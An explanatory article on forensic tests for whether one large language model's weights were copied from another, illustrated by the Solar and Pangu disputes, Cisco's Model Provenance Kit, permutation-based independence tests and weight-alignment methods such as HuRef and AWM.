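The vectors (0.4, 0.5, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.5, 0.4) have a cosine of 0.73/0.77, or about 0.95, even though one rises where the other falls. Correlation subtracts each vector's mean, here 0.5, before taking the cosine. That leaves (−0.1, 0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0, −0.1), so the correlation is −1. For independent vectors of 4,096 entries, the correlation averages zero with a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016.

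### Comparing the score with known pairs

In its reanalysis, Sionic applied both measures to Solar, GLM, INTELLECT-3 and Phi. INTELLECT-3 is a real descendant of GLM. The company Prime Intellect made it by fine-tuning GLM-4.5-Air.

| Pair | Relationship | Raw cosine | Mean-centred correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | parent and fine-tuned copy | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Solar and GLM | disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
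| Solar and Phi | unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| GLM and Phi | unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |

One comparison with Phi would have been enough to stop the accusation, since an unrelated model scored at least as high as the supposed parent. The gap between 0.95 and 0.99 probably means little, because Sionic AI illustrated the Phi comparisons with the layer that had the highest raw cosine, and Solar and GLM also reached 0.99 in their highest-scoring layer. But an appendix lists all the matched layers of Solar and GLM as very close to 0.95, so the repository's raw cosines don't quite agree. The difference between 0.01 and 1.00 in the last column is far too large for this inconsistency to matter.

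Solar's developers might have inserted or removed blocks, in which case layer 10 of one model would correspond to, say, layer 12 of the other. To check, Sionic compared every layer of Solar with every layer of GLM. Layers in the same position had an average raw cosine of 0.950 and an average correlation of 0.013, compared with 0.940 and 0.011 for layers in different positions. A shifted copy would have produced a diagonal line of high correlations, and there was none. The small positive correlations may reflect structure that language models share, but they aren't evidence of copying, because they are almost the same for layers in different positions.

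Sionic also considered whether INTELLECT-3 matched so well only because its developers had frozen the normalization scales during fine-tuning. They had not, since more than 90% of the scales changed in each of the first three layers, though fewer than 10% did from the fourteenth layer on. But the changes were small, averaging about 0.0005 in the first layer and 0.000001 in layer 40.

This makes INTELLECT-3 a good example of ordinary fine-tuning, but it is only one, lightly modified descendant. Further training on hundreds of billions of tokens could leave a correlation well below 1. Deliberate disguise is a bigger problem. If a copyist reordered the entries of the vectors that pass between blocks, the raw cosine with the parent would stay around 0.95, but the correlation would drop to about zero. Sionic's result invalidates Ko's evidence and makes an undisguised copy very unlikely, but Sionic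 concludes that normalization scales alone can't decide whether one model derives from another. The remaining evidence for independence has to come from Upstage's training records.

A second dispute in the same contest involved a real match. An analysis that circulated among developers compared the vision encoder (the component that turns images into vectors) in a Naver Cloud model with the one in Alibaba's Qwen models. Lee gives a cosine of 99.51% and a Pearson correlation of at least 98.98%. Naver acknowledged the reuse. AJP's *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components* (2026) identifies the source as Qwen 2.5-VL 32B, whose licence allowed the reuse. Naver maintained that it had developed the language model itself, and a match in the encoder doesn't contradict that. The ministry nevertheless excluded Naver from the next stage, and Inven Global's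 *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026) reports that the encoder's weights were the reason. Cosines alone would not have distinguished the two cases, since they were 0.995 for Naver and up to 0.99 for Solar, while the correlations were 0.99 for Naver and 0.01 for Solar.

Good comparison pairs share the features that could raise the score without copying, such as the architecture, the width and the type of weights. Phi was a reasonable choice because it has Solar's width and is also a mixture of experts. Several such models from different developers would have been better, since a single pair can't show how much scores vary between unrelated models. The known descendants should also have had about as much further training as the accuser alleges, because a lightly fine-tuned copy sets the expected score too high if the alleged retraining was heavy.

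### Standard deviations and the Pangu dispute

During the Solar dispute, Lim Sung-bin, a statistician at Korea University, said that cosine similarity alone couldn't establish plagiarism. KoreaTechDesk reports that he called for checks based on variances and distributions. A check of that kind had caused a dispute six months earlier.

On 4 July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI alleged that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture of experts with 72 billion parameters, was derived from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Besides the query and key matrices, attention uses a value matrix $W_V$, which determines what one token passes to another, and an output matrix $W_O$, which converts the result back into the model's main vector. For each type of matrix, the researchers compute the standard deviation of the entries in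 every layer and treat the resulting profile across layers as a fingerprint. Zhang (2025) reports a correlation of 0.927 between the profiles of Pangu and Qwen.

Unlike with an entry-by-entry comparison of weights, a copyist can't defeat this method by shuffling hidden units, because reordering the rows or columns of a matrix leaves its standard deviation unchanged. The method also works on matrices of different sizes. But it discards almost all the information in each matrix, reducing the nearly 17 million numbers in a 4096 × 4096 matrix to a single standard deviation.

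The remaining profiles can easily look alike in unrelated models. If the weights become steadily larger from the first layer to the last in both models, their profiles will correlate strongly whatever the individual weights are. For example, the profiles (1, 2, 3, 4) and (1, 3, 4, 6) have a correlation of 0.99. Subtracting the average (mean-centring) doesn't remove the trend. Solar and GLM show that independent models can share such trends. Sionic found that the normalization scales after attention grow with depth in both models. The length of the vector they form rises from about 10 in Solar's first layer to around 70 in some later ones, and reaches 100 to 140 in GLM's deeper layers. A correlation of 0.927 is therefore hard to interpret without the scores of many independent models with a similar depth and training recipe.

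HonestAGI's *LLM Fingerprint* anticipates part of this objection, conceding that some models may overlap in their value and output matrices. The group replied that Pangu resembled Qwen almost everywhere, including in the query and key matrices, the feed-forward layers and the normalization scales, and that so many coincidences were unlikely. But the resemblances may not be independent, which would weaken this argument. The starting scale of the weights, the learning rate and the other training settings affect all the matrices at once, so two teams that used similar settings could get several matching profiles.

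Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the charge on 5 July, saying it had not based the model on "incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied*, 2025). It also cited architectural innovations and its use of Huawei's own Ascend chips. The chips have no bearing on descent, since a developer can continue training a copied model on any hardware. The accusers had also found a 2024 copyright notice of Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's code. The lab acknowledged using other open-source code and said it had followed the relevant standards (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). Reused code, like a reused tokenizer, doesn't show that anyone reused weights.

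The public evidence doesn't settle the matter. Zhang describes the accuser as unnamed, and the analysis later disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder found an archived copy. Comparing the entries of the two models' attention matrices would be a more direct test. Upcycling normally keeps these matrices, so if Huawei had upcycled Qwen, their entries would still line up with Qwen's unless later training had been very long or someone had scrambled them. A high correlation between the entries would be much better evidence than a high correlation between their standard deviations.

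### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

Cisco released its Model Provenance Kit in April 2026 as free software that automates this kind of first check. It works in two stages. The first is the configuration check, which can return a confirmed match without using the weights. The second stage handles the remaining pairs by computing five signals from the weights. Cisco explains in the documentation how the toolkit calculates each one:

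| Signal | Calculation | What unrelated models may share |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding anchor similarity | Cosines between the embeddings of chosen tokens within each model, then the correlation between the two models' sets of cosines | Tokens with related meanings lie close together in both |
| Embedding norm distribution | A histogram of the lengths of the embedding vectors, then a cosine | Histograms have no negative entries |
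| Norm layer fingerprint | All normalization scales in one vector, then a cosine | The scales are mostly positive |
| Layer energy profile | The overall size of the weights in each layer, then a correlation | Weights that grow with depth |
| Weight-value cosine | A statistical summary of each layer, then an average cosine | Summaries may include quantities that are always positive |

The norm layer fingerprint is the same raw cosine that misled Ko, and Cisco adopted it four months after his apology. The layer energy profile resembles the Pangu comparison and has the same weakness. Cisco also describes the last signal in two different ways. Its announcement describes a direct comparison of weight values, while its other account describes a cosine between statistical summaries. For independent models, the direct comparison should give a value close to zero, but the cosine need not.

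To protect against these errors, the toolkit gives some signals more weight than others. Cisco sets the weights using Cohen's d, which is the difference between the average scores of related and unrelated pairs, divided by the spread of the scores. Suppose a signal averages 0.99 for related pairs and 0.96 for unrelated ones, with a spread of 0.03. Its Cohen's d is 1. A signal that averages 0.95 and 0.05 with a spread of 0.1 has a Cohen's d of 9, so it gets far more weight. The score therefore depends on the known pairs used to set the weights. If the toolkit can't compute a signal, for instance because the models have different numbers of layers, it leaves that signal out and rescales the others. Two pairs can therefore get the same total from different sets of signals.

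In its test on 111 pairs, Cisco counted a score above 0.70 as a match. It reports that the toolkit recognised every ordinary fine-tuned or quantized derivative and every derivative that another organisation had released under a new name. The toolkit also rejected every unrelated pair that shared a tokenizer, and it correctly found no match between OpenLLaMA and Llama 2. These results may overstate the toolkit's accuracy, because the benchmark used to weight the signals also had 111 pairs, according to the documentation. If these are the same pairs, Cisco tested the toolkit on examples it had already used to tune it.

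Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes in a model's structure. In one type of case, developers had distilled a model with 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers into one with 4 layers and vectors half as long. In the other, they had completely rebuilt the vocabulary before continuing to train on specialised text. Both descriptions fit related pairs that the toolkit missed, although one of the four errors seems to have been a false match. A distilled student may have begun from random weights, so missing such a pair isn't necessarily a failure of weight comparison. Missing a pair with a rebuilt vocabulary is more troubling, because most of the parent's weights could still be there. Rebuilding the vocabulary disrupts the two signals that depend on the embedding table, and a copyist might replace that table anyway.

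The toolkit can also search a database for a model's likely parents. It first discards candidates that are not in the suspect model's size class or an adjacent one. The four classes are up to 1 billion parameters, 1 to 10 billion, 10 to 40 billion, and above 40 billion. If a developer upcycled a model with 7 billion parameters into one with more than 40 billion, the search would never compare the child with its parent.

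Chang and colleagues tested the five weight signals without the configuration stage, using a catalogue of 184 models. They looked at the 15 nearest neighbours of each of 37 models in NVIDIA's Nemotron family. For the 22 that NVIDIA had built on Qwen weights, Qwen models made up 20.9% of the neighbours on average, compared with 12.0% of the catalogue. The share was 11.9% for models that NVIDIA had trained from its own weights and zero for those it had built on Llama. The signals partly reflect descent, but a Qwen model among the nearest neighbours is a poor basis for an accusation, since Qwen models also appeared near models with no documented Qwen weights. Chang and colleagues warn that the scores are not calibrated probabilities, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% chance that two models are related.

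## Testing statistically whether two models were trained independently

The accusation against Solar Open failed because its author had not checked how similar two unrelated models would look. Good comparison models can be hard to find, since they need the right architecture and a separate, documented origin. Zhu and colleagues instead create comparison models by reordering the hidden units of the reference model. If the suspect model resembles these reordered copies as closely as it resembles the original, the resemblance is no evidence of descent.

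The null hypothesis is that the reference model's finished weights, $\theta_1$, are independent of the suspect's, $\theta_2$.

### Why no retraining is necessary

Let $\pi$ be some reordering of the hidden units in a layer. The test rests on two assumptions about how the reference model came about. One is that the initialization is as likely to produce $\pi(\theta^0)$ as $\theta^0$. Ordinary initializations meet this condition because they draw the weights of every hidden unit from the same distribution, so no position in the layer is special. The other assumption is that training commutes with reordering:

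$$A(\pi(\theta^0)) = \pi(A(\theta^0)).$$

Reordering the units and then training must give the same result as training and then reordering. Adam and the other standard algorithms meet this requirement because they apply the same update rule at every position. Giving unit 1 a higher learning rate than unit 2 would violate it.

Suppose the random draw had swapped the starting weights of units 5 and 80 in the reference model. That start was exactly as likely as the real one, and training would have produced the same finished model with the two units swapped. The swapped model was therefore as likely an outcome as the real one, and an auditor can make it in moments without any training. An independently trained suspect model is equally likely to match either order better, but a descendant tends to match the original order better because its unit 5 developed from the reference model's unit 5.

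This saves a lot of computation. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) instead calibrates a similarity score against $n$ separately trained models, so the p-value cannot go below $1/(n+1)$. With seven unrelated models, the number in the paper's case study on Llama 2, the p-value could not go below 0.125. Models fine-tuned from the same base don't count separately, so an auditor who wanted a p-value of 0.01 would need 99 models, each trained from a different random start.

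Dropout, a technique that switches off random hidden units during training, complicates the argument. Any fixed pattern of switched-off units applies to specific positions, so training no longer commutes exactly with reordering. Zhu and colleagues prove that the argument needs only a weaker condition, which is that reordering the units before training gives the same distribution of finished models as reordering them afterward. They add that developers of language models rarely use dropout now.

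Neither assumption concerns the suspect model, so developers who know how they trained their own model can rely on the false positive rate without trusting the other side's claims. But the test will probably miss a copy if someone fine-tunes the stolen model and then shuffles its hidden units.

### The permutation test

The auditor first picks a similarity score $\phi$, for example the distance between the two models' weights with a minus sign in front, and computes it for the real pair. The auditor then draws $T$ random reorderings $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_T$, applies each to the reference model, and computes the score between each reordered copy and the suspect. The p-value is

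$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{t : \phi(\pi_t(\theta_1), \theta_2) \ge \phi(\theta_1, \theta_2)\}}{T+1}.$$

This is the usual formula for permutation tests, and it also appears in *Conditional independence testing through marginal permutation* (2026). The added 1 counts the original order among the arrangements. If the models are independent, the original is equally likely to take any of the $T+1$ ranks, so $p$ falls at or below 0.05 at most 5% of the time. Zhu and colleagues break ties at random, which keeps the ranks equally likely.

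The original order and 99 reorderings make 100 arrangements. Even if the original ranks first, $p$ is 1/100, because it would also rank first by chance once in a hundred times if the models were unrelated. Reaching a $p$ of one in a million would take 999,999 reorderings, each followed by a comparison of billions of weights.

The test would have prevented Ko's mistake. An auditor can also reorder the 4,096 entries of the vectors that pass between blocks, which reorders the normalization scales in the same way. If Ko had shuffled GLM's scales and recomputed their raw cosine with Solar's, he would still have got about 0.95. At the average correlation Sionic later found, 0.013, roughly one shuffle in five would score higher than the original order in a typical layer.

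The permutation test gives a valid p-value with any similarity score, though a badly chosen score misses more descendants. Earlier researchers had rejected the distance between weights as a test because some related models lie farther apart than some unrelated ones. Zhu and colleagues used the same distance as the score in the permutation test, and it reliably separated related from unrelated pairs. They suspect this works because the comparison with reordered copies puts the distances on a common scale. For instance, a model with unusually large weights is far from every other model, including the reordered copies of its own parent.

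### Matching hidden units

To get p-values below $1/(T+1)$, Zhu and colleagues use a score whose distribution they can work out for independent models. They take the matrix $U$, which has one row per hidden unit, from the same feed-forward layer of both models and compute the cosine similarity between every row of one and every row of the other. A standard assignment algorithm then pairs the units one-to-one so that the total similarity is as large as possible. In a parent and its fine-tuned copy, unit 1 should pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. If the models are independent, every one-to-one pairing is equally likely, by the same symmetry as before.

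Spearman's rank correlation measures how close the partners come to the original order:

$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{h(h^2-1)},$$

where $h$ is the number of hidden units and $d_i$ is the difference between the number of unit $i$ and the number of its partner.

Take a layer with six units, and suppose the partners of units 1 to 6 are 2, 1, 3, 4, 6 and 5. Four units are off by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4 and

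$$r = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{6 \times 35} \approx 0.886.$$

If the partners were 4, 1, 6, 2, 5 and 3, the squared differences would add up to 32 and $r$ would be only 0.09.

To turn $r$ into a p-value, Zhu and colleagues compute $t = r\sqrt{(h-2)/(1-r^2)}$ and compare it with Student's t-distribution with $h-2$ degrees of freedom. For the partners 2, 1, 3, 4, 6 and 5, $t$ is about 3.82 and the p-value is about 0.009. The exact p-value is 12/720, or about 0.017, because 12 of the 720 possible orders of six units are at least this close to the original. The formula is far more accurate for a Llama 7B layer, which has 11,008 hidden units, but it is still an approximation for extremely small p-values. A p-value of $10^{-308}$ therefore means that the match is much too close to be chance, not that its probability is literally $10^{-308}$.

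The matching can succeed even after heavy retraining because each unit's true counterpart only has to be closer than the other candidates, not close in absolute terms. If unrelated rows of 4,096 entries behaved like random vectors, their cosines would have a standard deviation of about 0.016, and the highest among 11,008 candidates would be around 0.06. A unit whose cosine with its ancestor had dropped to 0.2 would still be matched correctly. Real unrelated units are probably somewhat more alike than random vectors, but the gap between 0.06 and 0.2 leaves ample room for that.

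Zhu and colleagues also run a version of the test on activations, where each hidden unit's row lists its outputs on a set of inputs. They use sequences of random tokens as inputs, but the choice of inputs doesn't affect the validity of the p-value.

### Combining the layers with Fisher's method

Each feed-forward layer gives its own p-value. Fisher's method combines $L$ of them into

$$X = -2\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ln p_\ell,$$

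which follows a chi-squared distribution with $2L$ degrees of freedom if the models are independent. The method requires the individual p-values to be independent of one another. They are, because one can reorder the hidden units of one layer without touching those of any other.

Suppose a model has 32 layers and each gives a p-value of 0.1, which is weak evidence on its own. Then $X$ is $64 \times 2.303 \approx 147.4$, whereas for independent models it has a mean of 64 and a standard deviation of about 11.3. The combined p-value is about $1.6 \times 10^{-8}$.

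Combining the p-values can also hide strong evidence from a single layer. If one layer gave 0.0001 and the other 31 contributed the average amount for independent layers, $X$ would be about 80.4 and the combined p-value about 0.08. An auditor who suspects that a developer reused only part of a model should look at each layer separately.

### Results on published models

Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on 21 public models with the Llama 7B architecture and documented origins, which form 210 pairs. In 69 pairs the two models had a common origin, and the tests found all of them. The p-values for the other 141 pairs were spread over the whole range, as they should be. Some of the comparisons with Llama 2 7B were:

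| Model | Relation to Llama 2 7B | Distance, 99 reorderings | Matching on weights | Matching on activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | independent | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.1 | independent | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Amber | independent | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| CodeLlama 7B | descendant | 0.01 | about $10^{-308}$ or less | about $10^{-308}$ or less |
| Llemma 7B | descendant | 0.01 | about $10^{-308}$ or less | about $10^{-308}$ or less |

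Llemma is the hardest case in the set. Its developers continued training from CodeLlama, so two rounds of further training, totaling about 750 billion tokens, separate it from Llama 2. The matching test detected both Llemma and CodeLlama, which Tong and colleagues' cosine threshold misses.

Comparing the models' predictions worked much less well. Zhu and colleagues measured how far each model's next-token probabilities diverged from those of Llama 2. CodeLlama's diverged more than those of the original Llama 7B and Amber, even though those two are unrelated to Llama 2 under this definition.

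They also ran the matching test on four larger models with the architecture of Llama 2 70B. For Llama 2 and Miqu, a leaked Mistral model, the p-value was again about $10^{-308}$ or less. It was 0.57 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.54 for Palmyra-Fin-70B.

The most useful control is a pair of 7-billion-parameter OLMo models that Zhu and colleagues trained on the same data from different seeds. They tested the pair after 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens. Matching on weights gave p-values between 0.64 and 0.82, and matching on activations gave p-values between 0.12 and 0.48, so shared data produced no false match. Eighteen billion tokens is less than 1% of Llama 2's training data, but these tests' guarantee comes from the symmetry argument, and the experiment only confirms it.

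Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, ran a similar control with a different weight test. They trained four models of 291 million parameters, using two seeds and two datasets. Models from the same seed matched clearly, but models from different seeds gave no significant p-values, even when trained on the same data. The attention matrices of models with different seeds showed some common block patterns, which suggests that shared data can produce similar features without making the weights match.

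### A version that survives reordering

A copyist can defeat the matching test without making the model worse, by reversing the order of the units in a copied layer. Suppose the layer has six units and each one pairs with its own original, so the partners are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. After the reversal, the partners are 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and $r$ drops from 1 to −1. The test counts only positive correlations as evidence, so it finds no link.

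The robust version of Zhu and colleagues' test relies on every hidden unit having a row in two matrices, the gate projection $G$ and the up projection $U$. They feed text from Wikipedia articles through both models and record the outputs of $G$ and $U$ in each layer. They match the two models' units once by gate outputs and once by up outputs, then correlate the two matchings with each other instead of with the original order. Someone who reorders the units of a copied model has to move each unit's rows in $G$ and $U$ together, or the model stops working. After the reversal, both matchings are 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, so their correlation $r$ is 1. For two independent models, the matchings should be nearly uncorrelated.

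Independent models are not guaranteed to give a correlation near zero, because the symmetry argument no longer applies. Reordering the reference model's units changes both matchings in the same way and does not change the correlation between them, so reordered copies supply no comparison distribution. The matchings could also agree without copying. Suppose two independent models each develop a unit that responds to line breaks, with distinctive outputs from both its gate row and its up row. Both matchings would then pair those two units. Enough such cases would push the correlation above zero, and no theorem rules that out.

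Zhu and colleagues therefore checked the behaviour by experiment. Over the 141 independent pairs, the output was spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, like a real p-value, and for all 69 related pairs it was about $10^{-308}$ or less. This is good evidence that a threshold such as 0.01 works roughly as intended, but 141 pairs are too few to estimate how often an independent pair would fall below one in a million. The pairs also overlap heavily, because developers trained only six of the 21 models from scratch, which makes 15 combinations of separate origins. Thakur and Khoury warn that the number of separate origins is what counts in calibration.

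The OLMo pair also gives a small reason for caution. The robust test's output fell from 0.81 after 100 million tokens to 0.44, 0.34 and finally 0.027 after 18 billion. This decline could easily be chance, but it would also occur if training on the same data slowly made independent models look related. Only a longer run could distinguish between these explanations.

### Retrained layers

Nobody can list every way of disguising a layer, so Zhu and colleagues tried a more drastic attack. In Vicuna 7B v1.5, a descendant of Llama 2, they replaced one feed-forward layer with a layer twice as wide that had random weights. They trained the new layer for 10,000 steps to reproduce the old layer's outputs on random inputs, then compared it with the corresponding layer of Llama 2. They repeated this for each of the 32 layers.

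The robust test detected a link every time. The output was between $10^{-614}$ and $10^{-323}$ for 30 of the layers and $10^{-174}$ for layer 32. The weakest result, about $10^{-26}$, came from layer 31, where the new layer had failed to learn its task. Its final error was 2.3, compared with about 0.01 or less for the other layers.

Zhu and colleagues present this as robustness, and the test is indeed robust against someone who copies a model. But the new layers began from their own random weights, so they are independent of the layers they imitate under the paper's own definition, and the test still found a link. It evidently responds to what the hidden units compute, and a layer trained to imitate another closely ends up with recognisably similar units. A tiny value from the robust test therefore doesn't prove that the developer reused that layer's weights. This may matter little in practice,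 since training a layer this way requires access to the original model's internals. An ordinary distilled student learns only from its teacher's final outputs, so it is much less likely to reproduce individual hidden units.

The same effect allows the test to work on models with no gate projection, such as GPT-2. Zhu and colleagues train a gated layer to imitate each model's first feed-forward layer, then compare the two imitations. The test gave a p-value of $3 \times 10^{-61}$ for GPT-2 and a fine-tuned copy, and 0.36 for GPT-2 and OpenAI's earlier GPT model.

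### Tracing individual layers

Because the robust test works on one pair of layers at a time, an auditor can compare every layer of one model with every layer of another. Zhu and colleagues did this for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and the pruned Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28. They counted a pair as a match if the test's output was below 0.0001. If that output behaves like a p-value, the expected number of false matches across all 896 pairs is about 0.09.

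Each of the smaller model's 28 layers matched a layer in the larger model, in the original order. The larger model's four unmatched layers were numbers 11, 17, 23 and 29, and this regular spacing of six is very unlikely to be an accident of the test. Meta had cut the number of hidden units per layer from 14,336 to 8,192. The matching also showed that in the first layer, the surviving units came from throughout the original layer, not just from the first 8,192 positions.

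For Llama 3.2 1B, the test found a source for only 13 of the 16 layers. Layers 7 to 11 matched layers 9, 12, 15, 18 and 21 of the larger model, so layers 12 to 14 may well come from layers 24, 27 and 30, but the test didn't detect those links. Heavier pruning seems to weaken the signal.

Zhu and colleagues applied the basic matching test to individual matrices in StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which appears to reuse parts of Mistral 7B. In the first block, the p-values were $6 \times 10^{-190}$ for the query matrix and $2 \times 10^{-16}$ for the embedding table, but 0.52 for the gate projection and 0.72 for the up projection. They didn't combine these p-values with Fisher's method because the results for different matrices in a block are not independent.

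### What a rejection leaves open

Rejecting independence, like finding a high cosine similarity, does not show whether one model was built from the other or both were built from a third. Vicuna 7B v1.5 and CodeLlama, for example, give a tiny p-value because both descend from Llama 2. A shared random seed could also lead to a rejection. Zhu and colleagues leave reconstructing model family trees to future work.

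A small p-value also doesn't show that anyone broke a licence. Naver's vision encoder would surely have failed a test of independence from Qwen's, but Qwen's licence allowed the reuse. A small p-value doesn't show intent either, since a developer may have started in good faith from a model whose uploader had lied about its origin. And a p-value of 0.5 from the basic test doesn't show that a model is independent if someone may have shuffled its hidden units.

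### Later tests with p-values

Zhang and Goldstein compute p-values from the embedding tables. They find the rotation that best aligns the two models' embeddings for the tokens they share. If one model descends from the other, each coordinate should line up with a single coordinate of its relative, so the rotation should be close to a plain reordering. They measure this closeness by a number $c$, which can be at most the vector length $n$, and bound the p-value by roughly

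$$p \le n!\, e^{-c^2/2}.$$

The factor $n!$ accounts for the search through all possible orders. The bound assumes that, for independent models, every rotation is equally likely. This is a stronger assumption than Zhu and colleagues', because it requires training to treat all rotations alike, not only all reorderings. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that Adam doesn't quite do this. Their test still works after someone reorders the coordinates, which makes the basic matching test fail, and it made no errors on LeaFBench, a public benchmark. That comparison didn't include Zhu and colleagues' tests, so it doesn't show which approach is more accurate.

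*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) extends exact testing to suspect models that an auditor can only query. Its tests rely on the order in which the reference model saw its training documents, so the auditor needs a record of at least part of that order. The tests also require either collecting a lot of text from the suspect model or retraining several models.

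Another method for query access, *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026), uses a permutation test with a different null hypothesis: that all the listed candidate parents are equally close to the suspect. Rejecting it shows that some candidates are closer than others, but the true parent may not be on the list, and an independent model that answers similarly could come out closest.

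## Comparing weights after heavy retraining or deliberate disguise

Reversing the order of a copied layer's hidden units defeats the basic matching test, and long retraining can push the cosine similarity between a descendant's weights and the original's below an auditor's threshold. Newer methods try to handle both problems. Some work out how the copyist rearranged the weights and undo it before comparing, while others compare quantities that a rearrangement can't change. AWM, a method of the first kind, has the best published results, but they come from the team that developed it.

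### Changes that leave the outputs the same

A copyist who wants to keep a model's abilities can only change its weights in ways that cancel out later in the computation. Zeng and colleagues work out which changes cancel out, starting with changes to the vectors that pass between blocks. Each block adds its result to the vector it received, so a change to that vector has to carry through every block until the model's last matrix undoes it.

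RMSNorm allows a copyist to make three such changes: reorder the entries, flip the signs of some of them, or multiply all the vectors by a constant, as long as they adjust the surrounding matrices to match.

Attention layers allow more changes to the weights that leave the model's output the same. When a model encodes position by rotating pairs of query and key entries, only the difference between two tokens' angles affects their score, so adding the same extra angle to both the queries and the keys has no effect. No such rotation comes between the value matrix $W_V$ and the output matrix $W_O$, so within a head, one can multiply $W_V$ by any invertible matrix and $W_O$ by its inverse without changing the output.

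A small example shows why some products of weights survive all this. Ignore positions, and let

$$W_Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_K=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_Q^\top W_K=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\3&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The attention score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j$, so it depends on the two weight matrices only through their product $W_Q^\top W_K$. Doubling the first row of $W_Q$ and halving the first row of $W_K$ changes both matrices but leaves the product the same, because the 2 and the ½ multiply the same terms and cancel.

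Swapping the two entries of $x$ does change the product, to

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and flipping the sign of the first entry instead turns the 3 in the original product into −3. The numbers have only moved or changed sign. An auditor can either put them back in place or use a summary that doesn't depend on their places and signs.

Zeng and colleagues' list of permissible changes has two gaps. For queries and keys it allows only rotations, but multiplying one pair of query entries by 2 and the matching pair of key entries by ½ also preserves every attention score, and the factor can differ from pair to pair. The more serious gap is that the list excludes general rotations of the vectors between blocks. Their proof rules these out because RMSNorm's learned scales multiply each entry separately, and a rotation would mix the entries. But one can multiply the scales into the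 matrices that follow and then set the scales to 1. RMSNorm then only divides by the vector's size, which no rotation changes. The pruning method SliceGPT relies on this property, so a good test should withstand general rotations too.

### HuRef

HuRef, which some of the same researchers presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, was an early attempt to use such products. Zhang and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, explain that it began as the cosine similarity between all the weights of two models, a version known as PCS. Reordering the weights defeats PCS, so HuRef's developers added three terms that combine the weights with the embeddings of chosen tokens.

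For tokens $a$ and $b$ with embeddings $e_a$ and $e_b$, one such term is $e_a^\top W_Q^\top W_K e_b$. Reordering the entries rearranges the embeddings and the matrices in the same way, so this number stays the same. Computing it for many pairs of tokens gives a table for each model, and the similarity score is the cosine between the two tables.

HuRef's score drops as retraining gets longer. In Zhang and Zheng's comparison, Vicuna scored 0.99 against Llama 2 7B, a Chinese version trained on another 13 billion tokens scored 0.50, CodeLlama 0.26 and Llemma 0.23. Llemma's score is still well above the 0.02 to 0.04 that Zeng and colleagues report as HuRef's average for unrelated models of similar size. Comparing it with scores for known unrelated pairs would therefore identify Llemma as related to Llama 2 7B, even though it falls below a fixed threshold of 0.5.

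The choice of tokens can also make unrelated models look alike. Zhang and Zheng showed this with Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5-7B. They repeatedly altered and recombined lists of tokens, keeping the lists that gave the highest similarity. After 100 rounds the similarity had risen from 28% to 95% with no change to either model, so an accuser should not get to choose the tokens.

### How AWM undoes a rearrangement

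AWM, presented at ICLR 2026, avoids that choice by using every token that the two vocabularies share. Zeng and colleagues found that about 100 shared tokens were enough.

In the embedding table, column 5 contains entry 5 of every token's vector. If a copyist has swapped entries 5 and 80, column 5 of the original will resemble column 80 of the copy. AWM computes the cosine $C_{kl}$ between every column $k$ of one table and every column $l$ of the other, then finds the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ with the largest total

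$$\sum_k |C_{k,\pi(k)}|.$$

This is an assignment problem, like the matching of hidden units in Zhu and colleagues' test. The absolute values allow for sign flips. Suppose a model has two columns and the cosines are

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}0.05&-0.93\\0.88&0.10\end{pmatrix}.$$

Pairing each column with the one in the same position gives a total of 0.15, while the crossed pairing gives 1.81. AWM would therefore swap the two entries and flip the sign of one because of the −0.93.

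It then applies the same reordering and sign flips to the first model's query and key matrices, and compares each matrix with its counterpart in the other model. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the transposed query matrices of matching layers, so that each of their $m$ rows belongs to one entry of the vectors between blocks. AWM computes $K_X = XX^\top$ and $K_Y = YY^\top$. Cell $(i,j)$ of $K_X$ measures how similarly entries $i$ and $j$ contribute to the queries. If a copyist has rotated the queries by $R$, then $X$ becomes $XR$, and since $RR^\top$ is the identity,

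$$(XR)(XR)^\top = XRR^\top X^\top = XX^\top.$$

The comparison of $K_X$ and $K_Y$ uses unbiased centred kernel alignment. After setting the diagonals of both to zero, AWM computes

$$H(K_X,K_Y)=\frac{1}{m(m-3)}\left[\operatorname{tr}(K_XK_Y)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^\top K_X\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top K_Y\mathbf 1)}{(m-1)(m-2)}-\frac{2}{m-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top K_XK_Y\mathbf 1\right],$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones and $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up the diagonal of a matrix. The first term is large when the two tables have large values in the same cells. The other two correct for their average levels, much as mean-centring does for a correlation. The score for the pair of matrices is

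$$\frac{H(K_X,K_Y)}{\sqrt{H(K_X,K_X)\,H(K_Y,K_Y)}},$$

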